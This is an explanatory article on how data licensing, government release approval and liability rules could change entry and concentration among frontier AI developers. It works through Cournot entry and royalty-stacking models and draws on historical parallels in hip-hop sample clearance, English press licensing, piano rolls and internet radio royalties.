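# How licensing and liability rules affect who can build frontier AI

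## How can permission and liability rules change who builds frontier AI?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its day, such as the models behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The few companies that train such models are called frontier developers. Lawmakers, courts and copyright owners are still settling what these companies must do before they train a model, before they release it, and after it causes harm. Each requirement adds to developers' costs, and an expense that is minor for one company can keep another from starting.

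Economists use "entry" to mean a new firm's arrival in a market, and "incumbents" to mean the firms already established there when a rule is introduced. Permission and liability rules can make entry more expensive, slower or riskier. How much that matters depends on how much entry would cost without the rules.

### What a frontier model costs

Developers train a model by running a very large neural network over text, images, code and other data, and adjusting its billions of parameters (internal numbers) until its predictions improve. More computation, or compute, has consistently produced better models. According to *Trends in AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. Cost grows more slowly because a dollar buys more chip performance every year.

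The computation runs on specialized chips in data centers, the largest of which draw nearly a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Spread over the life of the equipment, the total is about $8.5 billion a year, though Epoch AI calculates about $13 billion if the servers last three years and $7 billion if they last seven. Construction takes about two years.

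A newcomer can rent computing hardware instead of building its own. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Renting spreads the expense over time, but a large customer still has to commit to heavy spending. Anthropic disclosed in November 2026, in its filing to sell shares to the public, that it had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, most of it on compute and infrastructure (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). Of that, $70 billion is due within twelve months, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed that short-term compute costs it significantly more than compute under multi-year deals.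 If that holds across the market, a firm too new to sign a long contract pays more for the same chips.

Frontier AI developers spend far more each year than an ordinary start-up. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, including about $19 billion on research and development, against revenue of $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). It expected to burn another $45 billion of cash in 2026 (The Information, 2026, *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year*). Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, slightly more than its revenue, and nearly $10 billion went to compute and infrastructure.

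Little of the money spent on developing a frontier model pays for the training run that produces the finished model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only about $500 million of that going to final training runs. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) forecast that the largest runs would cost over a billion dollars by 2027. In July 2026, Poleg's chart of Epoch's data in *The price of the frontier* still showed the costliest run in the hundreds of millions. The gap between the cost of the final run and the cost of the research behind it matters for entry because a firm that can learn from the leaders what works skips much of the exploration. Epoch suggests that such a firm could replicate the results for a fraction of the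 original cost.

Some developers follow the leaders on much smaller budgets. Epoch AI broke down the 2025 spending of three developers. Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion over the year: $4.1 billion on compute for research and training, $2.7 billion on compute to serve its users, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. (These figures are based on press reports of the company's own projections.) MiniMax, a Chinese developer, spent $314 million in the first three quarters, including $142 million on research compute and $48 million on staff. Z.ai, also Chinese, spent $312 million in the first half, including $183 million on research compute and $72 million on staff. The breakdown does not list data separately. Developers took much of their training material from the public web without paying the people who made it, and a rule that ended this practice would add a new expense.

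### Who builds them in late 2026

Epoch AI estimates how much compute each of five top AI developers was using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

| Developer | Median estimate, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of the five's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
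| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

The intervals are wide enough that OpenAI may not actually be ahead of Google DeepMind. The five are also not entirely separate, since Google rents chips to its competitors and SpaceX has begun to rent some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

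The Chinese developers come behind these five. Epoch AI estimates that the six leading ones together earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, but their models are not far behind in capability. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* placed Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity skills. It was the strongest open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) on that measure. In early 2025, Z.ai was spending at a rate of roughly $600 million a year, a small fraction of what the leaders spend, so a rule that adds tens of millions of dollars in costs would burden a company like Z.ai far more than the leaders.

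### Three kinds of rule

A data license is a rights holder's permission to train a model on its material. The rights holder is usually a private party, such as a publisher, record label, photographer or website, and may refuse or set any price. A developer that needs data licenses must get them before training starts, and it may need thousands because each owner controls only a very small part of the training data. When many owners each set their own fee, the total can far exceed what a single owner would have charged for all the material, a problem known as royalty stacking.

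Release approval is a government's permission to release or deploy a model. A developer needs it after it has already paid to train the model. The developer must show an official that the model is safe enough, which takes tests, documents and staff, and then wait for a decision. Laws that only require a developer to publish a safety plan or report accidents do not amount to release approval, because the developer can release the model without permission.

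Under liability rules, a developer needs no permission to train or release a model, but a court may later order it to pay for harm the model caused. Under a negligence rule, the developer pays only if it was careless, while strict liability applies however careful it was. The developer's costs are insurance, precautions and the risk of a ruinous judgment. These weigh less on a firm that is judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay what a court could award. A court could collect far more from Anthropic, which had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026, than from a start-up with a few million dollars in the bank.

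In debate, "licensing" can mean a newspaper's consent to the use of its articles or a regulator's consent to the release of a model, so the two are easy to confuse. A developer might hold every data license it needs and still fail to get approval to release its model, and having both would not necessarily protect it from a lawsuit.

### How to measure concentration

Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. The US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, which score 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. In general, N equal firms score 10,000 divided by N, so a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms, as in a Minneapolis Fed illustration, score 1,000. US antitrust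 agencies generally consider a market moderately concentrated between 1,000 and 1,800 points and highly concentrated above 1,800.

Squaring the shares gives large firms extra weight, so the index rises both when firms disappear and when the survivors become more unequal. Its weakness is that it depends on how the market is defined. Snyder (2024), in *The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, illustrates this with testimony by Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, who told Congress in 2020 that Amazon accounted for less than 1 percent of a $25 trillion global market. The same problem arises for frontier developers. If the five in the table were the whole market, and shares of compute stood in for shares of sales, the index would be about 2,200, which is highly concentrated. If the five held only 70 percent of the relevant capacity and many small firms held the rest, it would be about 1,100.

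### How a fixed cost limits entry

A fixed cost is one that a firm pays in full however much it sells. *AI and the Economy* (Zeytoon-Nejad, 2026) describes AI systems as having substantial fixed costs of development and low costs of replication, which favors large firms because they can spread the development cost over more customers. Serving users can still be expensive, and by Epoch's figures Anthropic spent about 60 cents of each dollar of 2025 revenue on the compute to do it. But a firm must pay for research and training before its first sale, and one that cannot expect to earn that money back will stay out.

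A standard model of how many firms a market can hold goes back to the French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot. In 1838 he described firms that each choose how much to produce, knowing that the total determines the price. Suppose buyers will pay a price P = a − bQ, where Q is the total quantity sold, a is the price at which nobody buys, and b is how far the price falls with each extra unit. Each unit costs a firm c to supply, and each firm also pays a fixed cost F.

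With N identical firms, each one's best choice is to sell (a − c)/(b(N + 1)) units. The price then settles at c + (a − c)/(N + 1), so the margin on each unit shrinks as firms join. Multiplying margin by quantity gives each firm's profit before fixed costs:

(a − c)² / (b(N + 1)²)

New firms keep entering as long as this sum exceeds F. Entry stops when the two are equal, and solving for N gives the number of firms the market can support:

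N = (a − c)/√(bF) − 1

The quantity (a − c)²/b measures the size of the market in dollars and equals twice the total benefit buyers would get if firms sold at cost. A bigger market supports more firms and a bigger fixed cost supports fewer, but because of the square root neither effect is proportional. When the fixed cost quadruples, N + 1 falls by half.

Now suppose that a new rule costs every firm $50 million a year, and compare two markets that both start with nine firms.

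| | Large market | Small market |
|---|---|---|
| Market size, (a − c)²/b | $100 billion | $500 million |
| Fixed cost before the rule | $1 billion | $5 million |
| Number of firms before | 9 | 9 |
| Fixed cost after the rule | $1.05 billion | $55 million |
| Number of firms after | about 8.8 | about 2 |

Because the number of firms must be a whole number, the large market drops to eight firms and its HHI rises from about 1,110 to 1,250. In the small market, the HHI rises from about 1,110 to 5,000. The same rule costs each firm $50 million in both markets, but that adds 5 percent to the cost of entering the large market and multiplies the cost of entering the small one by eleven. A rule would have to cost each firm $3 billion to bring the large market down to four firms.

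A compliance cost of $50 million a year is about half a percent of Anthropic's 2025 expenses. It would be about 8 percent for Z.ai and about 12 percent for MiniMax, if both kept spending at their reported rate for the full year. Even 12 percent is much closer to the large-market case than to the small-market one, because raising the fixed cost by that much lowers N only from 9 to about 8.4. The small market is more like the market for a specialized model, such as one that reads medical scans, which a start-up might enter for a few million dollars. A compliance cost of this size would therefore do little by itself to reduce the number of frontier developers, but it could drive out many developers below the frontier if the rule also applies to them.

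A lump-sum license fee or a compulsory safety audit adds to the fixed cost F. A royalty that data owners take on each unit sold adds to the unit cost c instead, as do damages that a developer expects to pay in proportion to use. A royalty equal to a tenth of (a − c) lowers N from 9 to 8 in both the large market and the small one. The form of a payment can therefore matter as much as its amount, and small developers have reason to prefer a percentage to a flat fee.

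### Who gains when costs rise

In the model so far, no firm profits from the $50 million charge, because every firm pays it and firms leave only until the rest break even. Incumbents can gain when the rule costs them less than it costs their rivals. Steven Salop and David Scheffman explain in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a firm can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure burdens its competitors more and the market price rises by more than the firm's own cost per unit does. This tactic costs less than driving rivals out by selling at a loss, and it works even if the rivals survive, because higher costs make them sell less.

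Suppose that two of the nine firms in the earlier small-market example already have lawyers and a testing department and can comply for $10 million a year, while the others must each pay $50 million. The other seven leave, and nobody replaces them, because a third firm would earn about $31 million before fixed costs and would need $55 million to break even. The two that remain each earn about $56 million before fixed costs of $15 million, so each makes a profit of about $41 million a year, up from nothing. They should therefore welcome the rule, even though it triples their fixed costs.

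Whether firms can obtain such rules depends on politics. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, and that control over entry is among the things they most want from the state. A few firms with a lot at stake can organize more easily than millions of customers who each lose a little. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and had not admitted a new major carrier since its creation in 1938. Economists call it regulatory capture when regulation comes to serve the firms it regulates.

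Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, added in 1983 that self-interest is seldom enough to get a rule passed. His example was the ban on Sunday liquor sales in parts of the American South. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited from it because they had no legal competition on Sundays. The Baptists made the public argument, and the bootleggers had good reason to help the politicians who listened. "Bootleggers and Baptists" is now shorthand for such coalitions.

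Under the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory, a large AI company's support for a safety rule is not evidence against the rule. Bootleggers profited from the Sunday ban on alcohol sales whether or not it did any good, so their support did not show whether the ban worked. An incumbent may also back a rule because it fears the same accidents as everyone else, or because it already complies. It is more useful to compare what the rule would cost the incumbent and a newcomer, and to ask whether a cheaper version would protect the public equally well.

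### What the model leaves out

The firms in Cournot's model are identical, but frontier developers differ. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs have parent companies, Google and Meta, that own huge numbers of chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent theirs. A follower who copies what works faces a lower F than the leaders did. Both worked cases also begin with firms that exactly break even, so any new cost pushes someone out. Real firms may have profits to absorb it, or investors willing to cover losses for years. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*, reported that OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in a single quarter of 2026.

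Exemptions can make a rule favor newcomers instead of incumbents. Legislators often exempt small firms or apply a rule only to developers whose training computation exceeds a set amount, called a compute threshold. Such a rule raises incumbents' costs but not those of most newcomers, at least until a newcomer grows large enough to compete at the frontier and faces the full cost at once.

Waiting for a permit can cost a developer a lot of money even when the paperwork costs little. In early 2025, Z.ai spent about $52 million a month and took in less than $5 million. If an official had held up its next model for a month, the delay could have cost it roughly as much as the yearly charge in the worked cases. A delay costs an incumbent more in dollars, but the incumbent has earlier models on sale and substantial revenue while it waits.

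Uncertainty about approval may deter entry more than a fee does. A newcomer to the large market that must spend $1 billion before facing a one-in-five chance of refusal will enter only if approval would bring in at least $1.25 billion, because it has only a four-in-five chance of collecting that sum. With seven approved firms already in the market, an eighth would earn about $1.23 billion before fixed costs, so the newcomer stays out. Without the risk of refusal, it would enter even if it had to pay the $50 million charge. Data licenses create a similar risk, because a private owner can refuse a newcomer, or wait until it has spent its money and then name a price.

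## What happened to music when every sample needed a license?

Hip-hop producers faced both of these risks, outright refusal and a price named late. Sampling means copying part of an existing recording, such as a drum pattern or a few notes of bass, altering it and building it into a new recording. DJs had long done something similar by hand with two turntables. In the mid-1980s digital samplers let producers do it by machine, so a producer with a sampler, a microphone and a record collection did not need a band. By the end of the decade, samples supplied some or all of the backing on most hip-hop songs, according to *All Samples Cleared!*, a doctoral thesis on the period (McLeish, 2020).

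Most producers sampled without permission, but copyright owners who recognized their work could demand money, and the Turtles, Rick James and Queen all settled with rappers out of court. Some labels bought licenses in advance. An early license usually cost a single fee of $500 to $1,000, according to the law firm McPherson LLP's guide, *Pick me pick me the new copyright lottery*. The producers of the Beastie Boys' *Paul's Boutique* (1989) licensed the 105 songs they sampled for about $250,000, FindLaw reports. That count is uncertain, and *Creative License*, a book on sampling excerpted in PopMatters, says that no accessible paper trail exists and guesses at 100 to 300 samples.

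### Three court rulings

The first sampling dispute to reach a judgment concerned the rapper Biz Markie, whose song "Alone Again" used three words and part of the music from Gilbert O'Sullivan's 1972 ballad "Alone Again (Naturally)." Markie's lawyers had written to O'Sullivan's brother, who was also his agent, to ask for permission, but the label released the album without it. In *Grand Upright Music v. Warner Bros. Records, Inc* (U.S. District Court, S.D. New York, 1991), Judge Kevin Thomas Duffy began his opinion with the commandment against stealing, granted an injunction and referred the defendants to federal prosecutors. He treated ownership of the song as the only open question and did not discuss whether the copying was too slight to matter or whether it was fair use, the US rule that permits some copying of protected work without permission. Within two weeks Markie and Warner agreed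 to pay O'Sullivan a "substantial" sum, the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported.

Before this ruling, Warner already had a department that only obtained clearances (permission from every rights holder to use existing material), and every defendant who testified knew that a license was necessary. Even so, producers and scholars often date compulsory clearance from the ruling, which made it much riskier to go without a license.

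In 2005 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, went further and held in *Bridgeport Music v. Dimension Films* that recognition is irrelevant when someone copies a sound recording. The court wrote, "Get a license or do not sample." The case concerned two seconds of guitar from a Funkadelic record, which the rap group N.W.A. had lowered in pitch, looped and used in five places in "100 Miles and Runnin'." The trial judge had thrown out the claim because no reasonable juror would have recognized the source. Cronin reproduces the appeals court's opinion with a critical comment.

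The judges relied mainly on the wording of the copyright statute, but they also reasoned that a clear rule is easy to enforce and that nobody samples by accident. They expected the market to keep prices down, because a producer who finds a license too expensive can re-record the passage in a studio. Cronin argues that neither the history of the statute nor these policy arguments support such a bold rule. The court left open whether fair use might still protect a sampler. The trial court had split a single complaint against about 800 defendants into 476 cases, and this was one of them. The rule therefore gave the plaintiffs, who owned a catalog of much-sampled funk, a strong position in many other disputes.

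In *VMG Salsoul v. Ciccone* (2016), the Ninth Circuit refused to follow the Sixth Circuit's *Bridgeport* ruling. The dispute was over a 0.23-second horn chord in Madonna's "Vogue." The judges held that trivial copying of a recording is not infringement, just as it is not for a book or a photograph, and that the average listener would not recognize the chord. The plaintiff's own expert had at first misidentified what the producer sampled. The two courts still disagreed in 2026, according to Musicologize's *Bridgeport Music v. Dimension Films*. Nashville is in the Sixth Circuit and Los Angeles is in the Ninth, so a label that sells records in both places has good reason to clear every sample.

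### How a producer clears a sample

Clearing one sample takes two agreements, because every recorded song carries two copyrights. One covers the composition (the notes and words), and a music publisher usually controls it for the songwriter. The other covers the recording and usually belongs to a record company. The sampling artist's label often hires a specialist to find the owners and negotiate with them. *Copyright Management and its Effect on the Sampling Practice* (Morey, 2012), a study of British dance producers, notes that the two negotiations usually stay separate even when one corporate group owns both copyrights, because the group's record company and publishing company are distinct organizations.

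The owner of the recording normally wants cash. McPherson LLP puts the usual advance at $2,000 to $15,000, plus 2 to 7 cents for each copy sold. The publisher normally takes a share of the new song, between 15 and 50 percent. Within those ranges, the price depends on how famous the original is, how much of it the producer used and how well the new record is likely to sell.

These terms suit a song with one or two samples. If seven publishers each took the minimum of 15 percent, they would own 105 percent of the new song. McLeish could identify 23 samples in Public Enemy's "Night of the Living Baseheads" (1988). If each had a different owner, the recording licenses would cost between $46,000 and $345,000 in advances, and the publishers would want at least 345 percent of the song.

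Either owner can also refuse, or not reply. An artist can record a cover of a song without the owner's consent by paying a set rate under a compulsory license, but no such license exists for samples. The rapper A$AP Rocky, who could afford to pay, waited years to release an album because of sample clearances, according to WJLTA's *The "Veto Power" of Fragments*. De La Soul's 1989 debut stayed off streaming services during a dispute with the group's former label over who would pay for uncleared samples. Even after a new deal settled who would pay, the group had to re-record several songs because some owners "couldn't or wouldn't" clear the samples, according to Fordham IPLJ's *If we want good music we need to let people sample freely* (2023).

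Record companies passed much of this risk on to artists. According to *All Samples Cleared!*, a master's thesis by Brandão Saúde (2020), some contracts after 1991 required artists to clear their own samples and supply a version of each song without them. An artist who failed could lose the contract and have to return the advance.

A producer who hires musicians to replay a passage, a technique called interpolation, needs permission only for the composition, not the recording. The Sixth Circuit expected this option to hold license prices down, but it limits only what the recording's owner can charge. The producer still needs permission from the publisher, who can refuse.

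### Who the fees paid

One argument for clearance is that a producer who samples a drummer from an old record gets a skilled performance without hiring anyone. Studio musicians and their union favored a strict rule for that reason. Some songwriters also object when a new song changes the meaning of their own. O'Sullivan is the clearest example of a creator the law served well, because his side owned the copyrights and the infringers paid. None of the producers Morey interviewed wanted to abolish clearance for substantial samples.

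But the fees go to the copyright owners, and a band's drummer often isn't one of them. Clyde Stubblefield, whose drumming appears in more than 1,300 later songs, received next to nothing, according to Sabbagh (2019), in *Envisioning a Compulsory-Licensing System for Digital Samples Through Emergent Technologies*. Replaying a passage does create work for studio musicians, but usually not for those who played the original.

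Sampling can also increase sales of the older record. Most of the albums by George Clinton, Funkadelic's leader, were out of print by the 1980s, and Sabbagh credits hip-hop producers with reviving interest in them and prompting reissues. Schuster, Mitchell and Brown (2019), in *Sampling Increases Music Sales*, argue that sampling has this effect generally. If they are right, free sampling costs owners less than the lost fees suggest, because extra sales offset some of the loss. The money from those sales would still go mainly to the owners. A rise in sales is also hard to attribute to a sample if producers tend to choose music that is already coming back into fashion.

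### Why separate fees add up to more

Clearance also exposes producers to royalty stacking, and a simple model illustrates its size. Suppose Q = 100 − P producers are willing to license a set of samples at a total price of P. A single owner of the whole set earns P(100 − P), which is highest when P is 50.

Now divide the set among n owners, each with a sample that every producer needs. If the other owners' fees add up to S, an owner who charges f sells 100 − S − f licenses and earns

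f(100 − S − f)

This is highest when f = (100 − S)/2, or, rearranged, when f = 100 − S − f. Each owner's best fee, in other words, equals the number of licenses sold. Since that number is the same for all of them, they all charge the same fee, so f = 100 − nf. The solution is f = 100/(n + 1), and the total price is

P = 100n/(n + 1)

| Owners | Fee each | Total price | Licenses sold | Owners' combined income |
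|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 33 | 67 | 33 | 2,222 |
| 5 | 17 | 83 | 17 | 1,389 |
| 20 | 5 | 95 | 5 | 454 |

Both the owners and the producers end up poorer. An owner who raises a fee keeps the whole increase, but every owner loses revenue from the sales it drives away. If five owners appointed one agent to sell the whole set for 50, they would earn 80 percent more between them, and three times as many producers would buy. Adding owners raises the total price because producers need a license from all of them, whereas more sellers lower the price in the Cournot model of competing firms because buyers can switch between them.

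Since each sample has two copyrights, a song with one sample can be in the second row, and ten samples can involve 20 owners. Real prices may rise less steeply, because a producer who hasn't started recording can swap one drum break for another, which forces owners to compete. Once the song is finished, replacing a sample means remaking the song, so the owners' position is much closer to the one in the model.

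For *Creative License*, McLeod and DiCola interviewed more than 100 musicians, lawyers and others in the business, then estimated the present-day cost of licensing every sample on two albums. At that cost, according to Willey (2014), the Beastie Boys would have lost $7.87 on every copy of *Paul's Boutique*, and Public Enemy $4.47 on every copy of *Fear of a Black Planet* (1990). McLeod says in Techdirt's *How Copyright Law Makes Sample-Based Music Impossibly Expensive* that *Paul's Boutique* sold about 2.5 million copies, which would put the total loss on that album at nearly $20 million.

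These estimates assume the groups would have made the same albums at today's prices, which they would not have done. They are good evidence that nobody could now sell such an album at a profit, but weaker evidence of how much clearance costs a working musician, who can use fewer samples. The timing of payment matters more for entry. At the law firm's rates, advances for 105 recordings would total between $210,000 and about $1.6 million, due however many copies the album sold. In the entry model, advances are a fixed cost, which a small label has to spread over fewer sales.

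### Did clearance change the music?

Two scholars counted samples in songs released before and after *Grand Upright*. *How Copyright Affected the Musical Style and Critical Reception of Sample-Based Hip-Hop* (Sewell 2014) covers albums by five acclaimed acts: Public Enemy, the Beastie Boys, A Tribe Called Quest, De La Soul and Salt-N-Pepa. To include lighter pop-rap, McLeish used 307 hip-hop songs from the Billboard charts, about 50 per year.

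| Average samples per song | Sewell | McLeish |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 1989 | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| 1990 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1991 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| 1992 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 1993 | 1.9 | 2.5 |

Sewell's figures are mostly lower, partly because she counts a loop assembled from several records as one sample. Both series fall, but Sewell's drops in 1991, and Duffy didn't rule until December 17, too late to affect more than a handful of that year's records. Earlier legal claims may explain why the drop came before the ruling. De La Soul's label, for instance, gave the group a list of artists it could not sample after a costly lawsuit in the 1980s.

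The sharpest change is not visible in the averages. Songs built from a dense collage of samples disappeared, while songs with one or two samples remained common. In McLeish's data, the song with the most samples had 23 in 1988 and seven in 1993. Brief one-off sounds and accents fell from 26 percent of all samples in 1990 to 7 percent in 1993, while the repeated loops that carry a song rose from 44 to 59 percent. One would expect producers to economize this way if each sample had a separate price. The share of songs with a replayed passage also rose, from 38 percent in 1992 to 60 percent in 1993. Yet fewer songs had no samples in 1993 than in 1988.

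Changing taste could account for part of this. Dr. Dre's *The Chronic*, released in December 1992, made a smoother style fashionable, and many producers imitated it. Dre had live musicians replay old parts, partly to avoid license fees and partly to control each instrument. Cost and fashion both favored less sampling, so we can't separate their effects by counting samples. Chuck D of Public Enemy, however, said the group changed its style because of the expense of defending against claims. McLeish concludes that the ruling was an important cause but not the only one.

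Brandão Saúde found no such decline. She took 16 Billboard charts of hip-hop, rap and R&B, four a year from 1990 to 1993, and looked up all 800 entries in a database of samples. She used an interrupted time series, which projects the trend from before an event and checks whether later figures depart from it. The average number of samples per chart rose from 48 before the ruling to 63 after it, and the share of samples that were replayed rose from 19 to 26 percent. Neither change was statistically significant. The database was also more complete for later songs, which would make sampling appear to grow. And R&B songs, many of which had never relied on samples, could easily hide a decline among the heaviest users of samples.

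Together, the counts are fairly strong evidence that the cost and risk of clearing samples changed how hip-hop producers worked, especially those who sampled most, but much weaker evidence that one ruling in December 1991 caused the change.

### Did clearance concentrate the industry?

Requiring a license for every sample probably favored large labels, which had clearance staff, money for advances and big catalogs of their own to sample from. Large labels were also reluctant to sue each other, since each expected to need the other's recordings later. A small label with no catalog lacked that protection. Sabbagh argues that legal sampling has become mostly a privilege of the rich and well connected.

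Brandão Saúde tested the theory that artists would seek the protection of a major label once sampling became legally risky. Instead, the share of charting songs from labels that the six major companies owned or co-owned gradually fell, with no statistically significant break at the ruling. When she added independent labels that a major distributed, the decline became significant in two of three tests, though only at the lenient 90 percent level.

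This is weak evidence for or against concentration. Eight charts from before the ruling and eight from after could reveal only a large effect. The majors also had little room to grow, since their labels already supplied about 40 of the 50 songs on a typical chart before the ruling. Most importantly, charts list only successful records, so they would miss any records that small labels never released because of clearance.

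The industry's longer-term concentration has explanations other than sample clearance. The six majors already accounted for about 90 percent of US record sales at the start of the 1990s. Mergers later reduced them to three, and one study that Brandão Saúde cites dates the majors' purchases of independent rap labels to 1997, six years after *Grand Upright*. Independents were also struggling with the cost of switching from vinyl to CDs and losing their most popular bands to the majors. But cheaper recording equipment let newcomers make records for very little money, which could have hidden any harm that clearance did.

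Hip-hop did not shrink either. Lee and Mimler report in *'Do the Right Thing' or 'Fight the Power?'* that hip-hop and rap made up 21.7 percent of US music consumption in 2018, more than any other genre. A newcomer who could not afford samples could re-record a part from an old song, program a drum machine or buy a melody from producers who now compose them specifically for sampling. Because of these substitutes, clearance could make one style of record prohibitively expensive without closing the market to new musicians.

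## How did other creative fields respond to clearance rules?

A musician who could not clear a sample could still make a different kind of record. English printers in the late seventeenth century had fewer options, because the law limited who could run a press as well as what they could print.

### Printing in England

Charles II partly blamed the civil war on the "exorbitant Liberty of the Press," and Parliament responded with the *Licensing of the Press Act 1662*. Nobody new could become a master printer, the head of a printing house, until deaths and departures reduced their number to twenty. After that, the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London were to fill each vacancy. Anyone newly allowed a press had to give £300 in security against printing an unlicensed book. The limit of twenty did not include the king's printers or the universities' printers. Printing was legal only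 in London, York, Oxford and Cambridge.

A new book needed two permissions. An official licenser had to approve its contents, much as a government might approve the release of an AI model. The publisher also had to enter the title in the register of the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers. Registration protected the book from rival editions. *Liberating the Press* (Kazan, 2023) argues that the government gave the guild its privileges partly in return for help in catching seditious printers. The Crown wanted to suppress sedition and the guild wanted protection from competition, so they formed a "bootleggers and Baptists" coalition. Within the guild, printers wanted to limit the number of printers, while booksellers wanted more of them because competition made printing cheaper.

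Enforcement was poor. There were 60 or 70 master printers in 1660 and still 35 in 1668, even after the plague and the Great Fire had reduced their number. Licensers worked without pay and often did not finish the books they approved. One historian examined 458 items printed in 1668 and found that only 52 carried a license. According to Kazan, the government mainly used a missing license as grounds for acting against publications it disliked for other reasons.

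The House of Commons let the Licensing Act 1662 expire in 1695. *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (Deazley, 2008) shows that the Commons objected to the restraint of trade and to the guild's monopoly on classical authors, and that free speech had little to do with the decision. The philosopher John Locke had complained that the guild sold badly printed Latin texts at "excessive rates," and his friend Edward Clarke presented the objections.

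London had 50 printing presses in 1695 and 150 ten years later, according to Kazan. A printer set up in Bristol the month the Act expired, and others followed in Shrewsbury and Exeter by 1698. England had one newspaper at the start of 1695 and three more by the end of the year. How quickly a printer moved into Bristol is good evidence that the law had been keeping printers out. The growth in London is harder to attribute to the Act's expiry, because new institutions of public credit were also increasing the demand for reliable news. Since most printers had ignored the licensers, the limits on how many printers there could be and where they could work had probably restricted entry more than the review of contents had.

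The guild lobbied to get its protection back, and in 1710 Parliament passed the Statute of Anne, the first copyright law. It again gave owners exclusive rights in particular books but did not bring back the limit on printers.

### Piano rolls and the two-cent license

A player piano plays from a roll of perforated paper. A federal court ruled in 1888 that such a roll did not infringe the copyright in the song, so manufacturers needed no permission to make one. The Aeolian Company, a leading manufacturer, paid songwriters anyway. In 1902 it signed contracts with many of the major music publishers for the right to make rolls of their songs, if a court ever decided that such a right existed. It also agreed to fund a lawsuit to establish the right, and had spent $50,000 on legal fees by 1906, according to Mostly IP History's *Player Pianos and the Origins of Compulsory Licensing* (2018).

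Aeolian was paying to create a rule requiring permissions it had already secured. Winning would have obliged it to pay royalties, but its rivals could have lost access to the songs altogether. This was an unusually pure case of raising rivals' costs. Aeolian had more than 80 publishers under contract, according to a congressional report quoted in a study by the law professor Harry Henn, printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Copyright Law Revision* (1960). The contracts covered all the music a publisher owned or might acquire. A lawyer for rival manufacturers told Congress in 1906 that the proposed right would give one company a monopoly on rolls. He said his clients were willing to pay composers, provided every manufacturer could use the music on payment.

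The Supreme Court ruled against Aeolian's side in 1908. In the Copyright Act of 1909, Congress then gave composers control over mechanical reproduction, subject to a compulsory license. Once an owner had allowed anyone to put a song on a roll or record, anyone else could do the same for two cents a copy. Owners could still keep a song off rolls entirely, but they could no longer sell the rights to one manufacturer and refuse the rest.

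Legislators also considered royalties of 5 or 10 percent of the price, and a one-cent rate for small disks, before settling on two cents. They regarded two cents as about 5 percent of the manufacturer's price, which implies an average price of 40 cents, and makers of cheap records complained that it was too much. The rate was still two cents when Henn wrote in 1956, but inflation had removed about two-thirds of its value, which benefited record companies at the composers' expense.

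Nobody can know whether Aeolian would have monopolized the business, because Congress acted first. The treasurer of the publisher that brought the lawsuit said the danger was greatly exaggerated. A pamphlet written at Aeolian's request pointed out that the company had not signed every publisher and that its contracts left out sound recordings. The treasurer and Aeolian both had an interest in playing down the danger. Mostly IP History finds that even the pamphlet leaves the impression that Aeolian would have dominated player pianos. The license dealt only with control of the songs. About ten years later, the Federal Trade Commission investigated Aeolian over price-fixing and other antitrust claims and ordered it to stop.

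### Internet radio and rates by size

A compulsory license prevents rights holders from refusing a newcomer, but the newcomer may still be unable to afford the price. American internet radio stations could play any commercial recording under a compulsory license, and in June 2002 the Librarian of Congress set the rate at 0.07 cents per song per listener. Because the fee rose with audience size regardless of revenue, a hobby station that became popular could owe more than it earned. A station with an average of 500 listeners and 15 songs an hour would owe about $46,000 a year, even if it earned nothing.

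In November Congress passed the Small Webcaster Settlement Act, which let the record industry's royalty collector agree to different terms for small stations. For 2003 and 2004 those stations could pay 10 percent of their first $250,000 in revenue and 12 percent of anything above it, or 7 percent of their expenses, whichever was more. If the station in the example took in $50,000 and spent $60,000, it would owe $5,000 instead of $46,000.

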